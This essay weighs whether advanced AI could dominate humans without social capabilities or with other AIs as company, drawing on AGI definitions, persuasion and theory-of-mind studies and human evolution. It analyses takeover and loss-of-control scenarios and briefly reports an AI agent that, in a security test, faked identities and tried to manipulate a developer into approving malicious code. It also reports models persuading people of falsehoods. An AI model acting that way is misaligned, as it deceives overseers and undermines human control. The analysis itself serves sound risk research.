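# Could advanced AI dominate humans without social capabilities, and could other AIs replace humans as its company?

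## The argument that AI will always need human society

The social dependence argument is a reason to think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will not take control away from humanity. The argument is that intelligence grows out of social life, and social life for an AI means life with people, so even an AI capable enough to threaten humans would still need them. Part of its appeal is that it does not rely on any safety technique or on the AI being kind.

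The argument concerns AI's need for other minds to learn from, talk to, compete with or work alongside. AI also depends on human labour. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said in the summer of 2026 that the singularity, the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, had already arrived. Yet humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. AI companies are working to remove this dependence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "replacement AI" for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. The social dependence argument would still apply to such a system, because it might need human teachers or company even if it had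 no use for human workers.

### AGI, superintelligence and domination

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks new to it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts it with narrow AI, which reaches that level only in particular domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is narrow AI, while a system that could keep a firm's accounts and then learn to do an unfamiliar trade competently would be an AGI.

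Hendrycks and colleagues set a more exact standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, weight them equally, and call a system AGI only if it scores 100%. They include social skills within these abilities rather than as a separate one. Theory of mind (working out what somebody else believes or wants) is part of reasoning, and reading emotion in a face is part of vision. An AI with no grasp of other minds could not be an AGI by this test, but it might come fairly close, since reasoning makes up a tenth of the score and theory of mind is one of five abilities within it.

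A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. For example, it could design a vaccine, settle an open problem in mathematics and draft a workable peace treaty, and do each better than the leading specialists. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) illustrates the gap with a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

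Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, in a definition that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, includes "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. By this definition, a superintelligence must have social skill, but how it acquires its abilities is left open. It might do so by living among people, by reading what they wrote, or with no company at all. The definition also leaves open whether an AI with poor social skill, and so not quite a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, could outdo humans by enough in other fields to control them.

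"Domination" here means lasting control over what happens to humans that humans can no longer reverse. Suppose AI systems run a country's power stations, banks and weapons, and the population wants to replace them but can no longer do so by vote, court order or off switch. Those systems dominate that population, even if everyone in it lives comfortably. Domination also does not require hostility. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that mere indifference to human values could make powerful AGIs a threat to human survival. They describe both a sudden path to AI power and a slow one, in which people hand over more and more decisions to systems that become ever harder to replace.

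Writers on AI policy more often use the term "loss of control", which is usually broader than domination. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. According to a summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, definitions vary a good deal, and only some emphasise that people have no clear path to regaining control. Those definitions come closest to domination. Axios reports that during an unusually permissive security test, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) from the company Anthropic created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. The agent had gone beyond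 anything its overseers wanted, but this fell well short of domination because no known harm followed and people kept the power to stop it.

### The three premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Surpassing humans requires capabilities that come from social interaction.
2. That interaction must be with humans.
3. An AI that needs interaction with humans cannot or will not dominate them.

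Therefore, advanced AI will not dominate humans.

Chalmers gives a good reason for numbering the premises of a speculative argument. Numbering them lets readers see what an opponent has to deny and assess what the opponent would have to accept as a result.

Premise 1 draws on human intelligence, the clearest example of high intelligence available. No person works out language, arithmetic and metallurgy alone. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than better individual brains, and expects the next leap to come the same way. In one of its examples, a Sumerian scribe runs a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the wider economy, and the paper describes the system as functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

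Premise 2 looks plausible because humans have so far supplied the material AI learns from. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Evans and colleagues regard what the models absorb as a compressed residue of human communication. An AI that gets its social intelligence from people might seem bound to keep needing them.

Premise 3 appeals to prudence, since anyone who depends on something has a reason not to wreck it. The words "cannot or will not" cover two possibilities. An AI that tried to subjugate people might fail because it lost the interaction that kept it capable. Or an AI might be able to subjugate people but choose not to, because it valued human company or foresaw what it would lose.

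Premises 1 and 2 together imply that any AI that surpasses humans needs interaction with humans, and premise 3 then rules out domination by any such AI. But the conclusion follows only if "advanced AI" means AI that has surpassed humans, and Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs would not have to be much more intelligent than people to be dangerous. AGIs could copy themselves in large numbers and might coordinate better than humans do. A system that merely thought twice as fast as any human could win at intellectual tasks with a time limit. If machines like these could take control without the socially acquired capabilities in premise 1, the argument does not rule out domination by them.

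The argument also shifts from where an AI's capabilities come from, in premise 1, to what the AI needs now, in premise 3. Somebody who learned to read from a teacher can still read after the teacher has died. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to mean that an AI needs human interaction continually, and a defender would have to explain why. Perhaps knowledge of a changing society becomes outdated, or perhaps new discoveries depend on criticism from other minds. Without such a reason, an AI could get what it needed from people during its training and do without them afterwards.

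### Three ways to resist the argument

An opponent of premise 1 argues that an AI might reach superhuman ability without any social interaction, through its own reasoning, experiments and computation. An opponent of premise 2 can accept that intelligence needs company but argue that other AIs, rather than humans, might serve as teachers, rivals and critics. Someone who grants both premises can reject premise 3 by arguing that an agent can need people and still control them.

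The question whether an AI needs company is easy to confuse with the question whether other AIs could provide it. Pollination offers a comparison. Whether an apple tree can set fruit without pollination is one matter, and whether only honeybees can pollinate it is another. A botanist who showed that bumblebees do the job just as well would have learned nothing about trees that receive no pollen. Discovering a variety that fruits unaided would not reveal whether bumblebees can pollinate the rest. (The comparison stretches to premise 3 as well: growers who depend on honeybees keep them in hives and truck them from orchard to orchard.)

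If a community of AIs with no human contact improved until it surpassed people, because its members taught and criticised one another, that would refute premise 2 but not premise 1. Premise 1 might even look stronger, because the improvement came from social life. If a single isolated AI outdid every human scientist, that would refute premise 1, but it would leave open whether AIs can replace humans where company does matter, such as in learning the unwritten customs of a profession. If the isolated AI failed, its failure would show at most that it needed company, human or otherwise.

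The argument works only if all three premises are true. Suppose someone gives premise 1 an 80% chance of being true, premise 2 an 80% chance if premise 1 holds, and premise 3 an 80% chance if both the others hold. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This figure is a poor guide to the size of the danger, because even if the argument fails, advanced AI might still never dominate anyone, for instance if its makers give it good values or people keep effective control of it.

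### Where the question arose

The modern debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Academic philosophers wrote little about the idea until Chalmers discussed it in his 2010 paper. He argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, followed by AI beyond human level and then superintelligence, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop prevents this.

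According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), he and Chalmers agreed in 2010 to invite commentaries on the paper from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others. The responses filled two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counts 26 contributions. About fifteen endorsed the idea of an intelligence explosion or were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it outright. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of those who rejected it, argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that superhuman intelligence would belong to a network of humans and machines, not to any closed system. Chalmers replied that designers could build embodiment and culture into an AI.

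The symposium dealt largely with whether superintelligence would come about. Later surveys of responses to AI risk covered whether anyone needs to act, given that AGI may come. Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed proposals ranging from doing nothing to regulating research to designing AGIs with safe goals. They concluded that ignoring the risk completely would require confidence in at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that people can do little effective work on the problem yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. The social dependence argument falls under the second claim.

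The numbered argument is a reconstruction, and most authors have defended only part of it. In 1863, for example, Samuel Butler suggested that machines would need humans to help them reproduce, which bears on premise 3 but not on learning or company.

In a 2026 essay in *Science*, Evans and colleagues firmly support premise 1. Their position on premise 2 is mixed. They expect humans to remain part of the social systems that produce the next leap in intelligence, but they also expect most of the minds in those systems to be non-biological. Some of their evidence counts against premise 2. They examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two language models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and found that the models produce something like a debate among several points of view. By prompting and amplifying this debate, they traced the models' advantage on hard problems to it. No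 human took part in the debate, although the models had learned from human text. On premise 3, Evans and colleagues do not argue that AI's need for people will keep people safe. They call for institutions in which humans and AIs check one another's power, which would hardly be urgent if that need were already enough to protect people.

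## What counts as a social capability, and what AI systems already have

The first premise of the social dependence argument is that surpassing humans requires capabilities that come from social interaction. "Social capabilities" can mean at least four things, and the premise is much more plausible for some than for others.

A village potter has all four social capabilities. She learned to throw pots by copying an older potter, who corrected her mistakes. This is social learning, which means acquiring abilities or knowledge from other minds by imitation, teaching, conversation or competition. The wheel, the glaze recipe and the words for both are part of her cultural inheritance, the stock of knowledge, language and tools that earlier minds left behind. When she haggles over the price of clay, she uses social skill, the ability to predict, persuade, deceive, negotiate with or cooperate with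 other agents. If she joins a workshop where some people dig clay, some throw pots and some mind the kiln, collective organisation, meaning division of labour and coordination, lets them fill orders that none of them could fill alone.

People usually acquire the four together, but they can occur separately. A castaway with a crate of manuals has a rich cultural inheritance but nobody to learn from. A toddler learns from other people all day but negotiates badly. Ants divide labour in large colonies without books or persuasion.

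The line between social learning and cultural inheritance is the hardest to draw, because a book is also the work of another mind. One workable rule is to count learning as social if another mind is active while it happens. A teacher can notice that a pupil has misunderstood a proof and try a different explanation, which a textbook can't do.

### Four hard cases

A mathematician could teach herself from library books and prove a new theorem without ever meeting a colleague. She would need no social learning for this work and hardly any social skill, but she would rely heavily on cultural inheritance, because the notation, the definitions and most of the lemmas came from other people. She would also have depended on company as a child, when she learned to talk and read from living people, though that dependence would have ended long before she proved the theorem.

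A language model can be in a similar position. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train a model on a large amount of unlabelled text, and only later on example prompts and answers and on human preferences between responses. A model that stopped after the first stage would have absorbed a great deal of human writing without having held a conversation. By the rule above, it would have cultural inheritance but no social learning. The later stages, in which people demonstrate and judge, come closer to teaching. Even if predicting human text counts as social learning because it is a kind of imitation, many of the people imitated are dead, and learning from them gives living humans no leverage over the model.

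A program that learns only by playing against copies of itself is harder to classify. Its programmers give it the rules of the game but no human strategy. A copy adapts and exploits mistakes, as a rival would, but it adds no outside knowledge. If a copy counts as another mind, the program learned socially without human company, which is a counterexample to premise 2 (that the interaction must be with humans). Otherwise, the program learned without social interaction, which is a problem for premise 1. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at several board games, though success at a game with fixed rules may not carry over to the wider world.

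The last case is a confidence trickster who reads people very well but has no wish for their company. A social need is something an agent requires from other minds, either to function or for its own satisfaction. The trickster has social skill without such a need. He needs victims only for their money, and would be happy to live alone once he had it. A chatbot that consoles people well may likewise get nothing from consoling them.

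### Superintelligence by definition

Taken literally, Bostrom's definition makes "a superintelligence without social skill" a contradiction. But suppose engineers build a system that designs software, drugs and weapons far better than any human laboratory but cannot tell when somebody is joking. It would be neither a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition nor an AGI by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its weapons would be no less dangerous, and people living alongside it would still want to know whether it could dominate them.

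*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) raises another objection to these definitions, arguing that most accounts of AGI treat intelligence as the property of a lone individual. It distinguishes ontological individualism, the assumption that intelligence belongs to a single person or system, from methodological individualism, the practice of testing an agent by itself instead of among other agents. Most AI benchmarks reflect both. The later test by Hendrycks and colleagues is also individualist, since it compares AI with one well-educated adult. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the choice between individual and social accounts of intelligence as both technical and a matter of values, because building a rival to an isolated human and building a rival to a whole society are different goals, and someone has to decide which, if either, is worth pursuing.

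This criticism supports premise 1 if "social capabilities" means collective organisation, since a system that outdid every individual chemist might still lose to the pharmaceutical industry. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues name Bostrom as an exception to the individualist habit, because he also compares machines with the combined intellectual power of humanity and treats firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. The criticism also doesn't require the members of a collective to be human, so a thousand AI agents that split up a research project would also be a collective.

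A model that answers questions about a story takes no part in the events, so its score may be a poor guide to how it would handle a live person. The most informative studies of social skill in current models have the model interact with someone.

### Persuasion

The best evidence of social skill in AI systems is for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the basic design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary recruits did, 5.6 points further than the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite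 competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

AI also did better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

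Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the best human group in the study, though a sceptic could say that its lead at full speed measured typing more than social skill.

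The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. All the conversations were text exchanges with strangers who had signed up for paid surveys.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with political campaign advertisements, using 19,145 participants. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and a short video by a human advocate raised it by about 14. The comparison favours the chatbots because they had a whole conversation, while the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds. The study also found mixed evidence that facts are what persuade people. Instructing models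 to rely on information made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models less so, and conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not shift opinion noticeably more.

Models can persuade people of falsehoods too. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans with a financial incentive at steering people taking an online quiz towards both right and wrong answers. Because domination has to last, it matters that Claude's influence waned over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

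### Reading beliefs and emotions

Persuading someone does not necessarily require working out what they think. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game to separate the two abilities. The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. Revealing everything fails, because the target then prefers a different proposal. In the hard version, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and values before deciding what to reveal.

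The first target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 won 6% of the hard games, no better than chance, while humans won 29%. When the researchers displayed the target's knowledge and preferences on screen, o3 won 65% and humans 22%. So o3 could use information about another agent's mind but did not seek it out. In the hard games, it asked fewer questions than humans and disclosed about twice as many facts.

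Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people playing the same role. In the hard version, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. It could apparently persuade people without first finding out what they believed, perhaps through rhetoric or because people volunteer more information than a program does. The researchers caution that o3's failure against the program might reflect weak planning or poor record-keeping rather than an inability to understand other minds. Stronger models have also since replaced o3, which dates from April 2025.

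GPT-5, a somewhat newer model than o3, did better on a different kind of test. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and 251 people played two games against computer opponents. In one, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the employee does well by anticipating how the employer will react to past choices. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model earned less than humans, and GPT-5 earned about the same as humans. GPT-4.1 reached the human level when it had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to match its opponent's and outperformed the humans. These results do not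 show that GPT-5 would have succeeded where o3 failed, because players in these games see their opponent's moves and never have to ask a question.

Older tests used stories. In a typical false-belief test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the reader has to say what that person thinks is inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these problems as six-year-old children do, in a study that used newly written stories to rule out memorisation. But when another researcher made the bag transparent, the earlier GPT-3.5 often answered as though the person could not see the popcorn. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a broader set of tests that compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as humans on irony, hints and false beliefs,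 but worse at spotting a faux pas.

Language models score high on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that ask, for example, what a person in a described situation probably feels, or how best to handle a colleague who has just lost his job and is in tears. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for humans. The human figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, several of which used students, so this is not a side-by-side comparison. Published test questions might also have been in the models' training data. However, ChatGPT-4 could write new questions that human test-takers found about as difficult as the originals, which would be hard to do from memorised answers alone.

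### Passing for human

In a Turing test, a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human, which takes imitation and deception. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges chatted with a person and an AI at the same time and then picked which one was human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that in a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

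Those results depended on a prompt telling the model what sort of person to play. Without it, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. According to UC San Diego, Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can seem human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so. o3 had similar trouble in the persuasion game, but did well once it was given the relevant facts about the other party.

The result extends beyond English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland played 36 games and gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided, although the researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. But in an earlier test with no time limit, described in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human. The unlimited time may have helped the judges, but GPT-4 was also weaker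 than the models that passed.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Two people can get the same score on a vocabulary test with different abilities if one works from memory and the other uses a dictionary. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes this objection using the idea of measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in each group that takes it. The paper argues that researchers cannot read a model's score as they would a human's until they have checked for this.

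Personality questionnaires have failed the check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into five traits as human answers do. This failure doesn't necessarily apply to emotion tests, which have correct answers, but it is a reason to check them.

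*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some direct evidence about what happens inside a model during a false-belief test. The researchers mainly examined one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found components that track when a representation, such as a person's belief or an out-of-date photograph, differs from the current state of the world. The model therefore seems to rely at least partly on general machinery that isn't specific to understanding minds, although the researchers leave open the possibility that it also has some belief-specific machinery.

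The objection is strongest against story tests and questionnaires, where a score matters only as a sign of some underlying ability. It is much weaker against the persuasion experiments. If people change their opinions or give away more money after talking to an AI, the AI has influenced them, whether or not it understands them as a human would, and that influence is what matters for domination. The underlying ability still matters for predicting where a model will fail, as o3 did when it had to find things out for itself.

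### Where the skill came from

Most of this social skill in current models comes from human writing, which is full of people arguing, flattering, consoling and lying to one another. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites one researcher's argument that the ability to solve false-belief problems emerged from learning to predict language. It also cites a study of 41 openly available models in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character in a story would know. Later training on human preferences probably adds to this skill, as do prompts that tell a model whom to play. Of the four capabilities, the main source is cultural inheritance, with some social learning.

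An AGI built by today's methods would therefore almost certainly have considerable social skill. An AGI without it is a hypothetical case that helps in asking whether domination requires social skill, but no leading system now in use is like that. Developers could build one only by training it on something other than the ordinary human record, or by removing the skill afterwards. Removing it might be difficult because, if the findings of Sahin and colleagues hold for larger models, some of the machinery that handles false beliefs also handles outdated photographs. A model that lost that machinery would also be worse at reasoning about many things other than people.

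## What human evolution and culture show about intelligence and social life

Humans are the only species with general intelligence, so any defense of premise 1, that surpassing humans requires capabilities that come from social interaction, has to start with evidence from them. Humans are also extremely social, and a child spends well over a decade learning from other people.

There is good evidence that social life helped produce human intelligence, although it points more to learning from other people than to outwitting them. There is much less evidence that machines would need company for the same reasons.

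### Why humans have large brains

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) reports that the human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines and is almost six times larger than expected for a placental mammal of human size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so bigger brains must have given our ancestors some benefit, but biologists disagree about what it was.

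The social brain hypothesis, associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, is that the hardest part of a primate's life is dealing with other primates. An animal in a group has to keep track of allies and rivals and judge when to cooperate. If one animal gets better at this, its groupmates are under pressure to catch up, which can lead to an arms race in intelligence. The main evidence is that primate species with larger groups, or larger grooming cliques, tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

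According to the rival ecological hypothesis, intelligence evolved because food is hard to get. Fruit ripens at different times in different places, and an animal has to dig up roots and crack nuts before it can eat them.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis extends the social account to explain what is special about humans. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) argue that people evolved unusual skills for learning from others, communicating and understanding minds. Small children use these skills to absorb the language, tools and practices around them, and abilities such as algebra come later, through culture.

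If Dunbar is right, the capability that mattered most was social skill. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, it was social learning.

The correlation between group size and brain size doesn't show whether large groups favour big brains or big brains make large groups possible. Some researchers doubt that group size matters at all. González-Forero and Gardner cite a 2017 study by DeCasien, Williams and Higham titled *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*.

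In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) regard human intelligence as thoroughly social, yet they treat the correlation between brain size and group size as a by-product. They think brains grew to store useful knowledge. In species that learn from one another, a larger group has more knowledge to copy, so brain size and group size rise together.

### Toddlers and apes

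Herrmann and colleagues tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes, which lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, had grown up in close contact with humans. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years from learning to read or starting school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

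Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or locating it from a noise. The other six were social, such as following somebody's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis was right, they should have matched the apes on the physical tasks and beaten them on the social ones.

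| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The largest gap was in social learning, where participants watched somebody solve a problem and then tried it themselves. Chimpanzees did better than children at some physical tasks. For instance, 74% used a stick to get an out-of-reach reward, compared with 23% of the children.

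This strongly supports the idea that human children start out with a gift for learning from people, not with a better grasp of objects or numbers. But the study did not follow the children to see how much of their later reasoning came from culture. The children had also already had two and a half years of human upbringing, so some of their lead may have been learned. And humans designed the tasks with the skills children need to take part in a culture in mind.

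Herrmann and colleagues also raise the rival explanation that the distinctively human ability may be reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children beat both kinds of ape at three causality tasks that called for a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues think this ability might have evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later, but an AI might still be able to develop it by studying physics. Sahin and colleagues found that a language model uses some of the same machinery for false beliefs and out-of-date photographs, which would fit that possibility.

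### A model in which cooperation shrinks the brain

González-Forero and Gardner tried to get beyond correlations by modelling how a brain helps obtain the energy it needs. In their model, a female divides her energy as she grows among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain stores skills, which she uses to obtain more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers took the energy needs of human tissue from published data. For each possible mixture of challenges, they let the growth strategy evolve and compared the resulting adult with a real human.

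The reconstruction that best fits humans had about 60% lone challenges against nature, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% contests between groups, with almost no contests between individuals. In this reconstruction, the social challenges make the brain smaller, because someone with a skilled partner can rely on the partner's skill instead of growing a larger brain. The percentages therefore don't measure how much nature and society each contributed to the human brain.

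Under some assumptions, contests between individuals led to larger brains, but the resulting creatures had bigger brains and smaller bodies than humans. When such contests were common, large-brained rivals could become so hard to compete against that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile.

These results count against the arms-race account of human intelligence, but much less against the cultural one. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only if young individuals kept getting substantially better at obtaining energy as they gained skills, without steeply diminishing returns. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, since a learner among skilled people has more to learn. But they did not model culture directly, and they call their analysis an illustrative starting point. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence.

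### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain" and argue that an invention doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. New ideas come from lucky accidents, combinations of older ideas and small improvements. At least 22 people invented incandescent lamps before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had both read Malthus. In a 2016 LSE press release, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter*, Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

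Henrich's model of 2004 gives a precise reason why numbers might matter. Each learner in a new generation copies the most skilled member of the old one. Copying is imperfect, so the average learner falls short of that person's skill by an amount α. Learners also vary, with a spread β, and a few may do better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With the distribution that Henrich used (a Gumbel distribution), the best of N learners exceeds the average learner by β ln N, on average. The group's top level of skill therefore tends to rise over the generations if

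β ln N > α

and to fall if β ln N is less than α. Take a craft for which the average loss in copying is five times the spread. Keeping it alive takes e⁵ learners, or about 148. If the craft is harder to copy and the loss is seven times the spread, it takes about 1,100.

In this model, people need a large group to maintain their skills because they copy each other imperfectly. Computer files can be copied exactly, and with exact copying (α = 0), even a population of one keeps everything it knows. An AI would still need some source of variation to improve, but it wouldn't need company to avoid losing skills.

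The evidence that larger groups innovate more is mixed. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research finding that Pacific islands with larger populations and more contact with other islands had more tools and more complex ones. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people developed more skill at complex tasks when they could learn from more predecessors.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from an experiment with paper planes. Flight distances improved over successive generations when participants learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as people with one predecessor. Larger groups had better planes to copy, but looking at several may have overloaded participants' memory.

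### What Tasmania lost

Tasmania is the best-known example of people supposedly losing technology because of isolation. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that Tasmanian culture then declined slowly until Europeans arrived. Henrich developed his model to explain this decline, proposing that isolation had left too few learners to sustain difficult skills.

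Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether Tasmanian technology declined at all. Bone points are the only type of artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to produce.

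Vaesen and colleagues also object to Henrich's assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person. In small-scale societies, children seem to learn mainly from their parents, and simulations in which children copy their parents produce no link between population size and skill. Henrich defends his assumption as conservative, because if skills decay even when everyone copies the best person, they will certainly decay when people can't. This supports the prediction that skills can decay, but not the claim that a larger population would prevent the decay.

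Field studies have not settled the matter either. Vaesen and colleagues found eight that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on cultural complexity, such as environmental risk. Only two supported the link with population size. One covered ten groups in Oceania. The other looked at small-scale food producers, among whom Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. (Mark Collard is an author of the critique as well.)

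Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither study allowed for specialisation. A larger society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who improve through practice whether or not they had exceptional teachers. This is a problem for Henrich's explanation, but it doesn't help a critic of premise 1, because specialisation is a form of collective organisation, one of the four social capabilities. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises theoretical work indicating that how people are connected may matter more than how many there are.

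The dispute over whether population size drives cultural change does not cast doubt on Muthukrishna and Henrich's more basic claim that nobody could recreate a whole culture in one lifetime. They note that intelligent explorers have repeatedly failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked local know-how. This evidence supports premise 1 better than the Tasmanian bone points do.

### Children without human company

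If people owe so much to culture, a child who grows up without it should be at a severe disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues expect that such a child would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, goes further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, claiming that feral children "become effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language when they return to human society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI endangers humanity, quotes and answers the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

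Chollet himself describes the evidence as relatively scarce, and it is also hard to interpret. A child living in the wild would miss out on food, safety and affection as well as conversation, and nobody can know how the same child would have developed in a family, so these cases can't show how much of the harm came from the lack of other minds. It is much less controversial that children ordinarily learn their first language from the people around them, although groups of children have occasionally created one among themselves.

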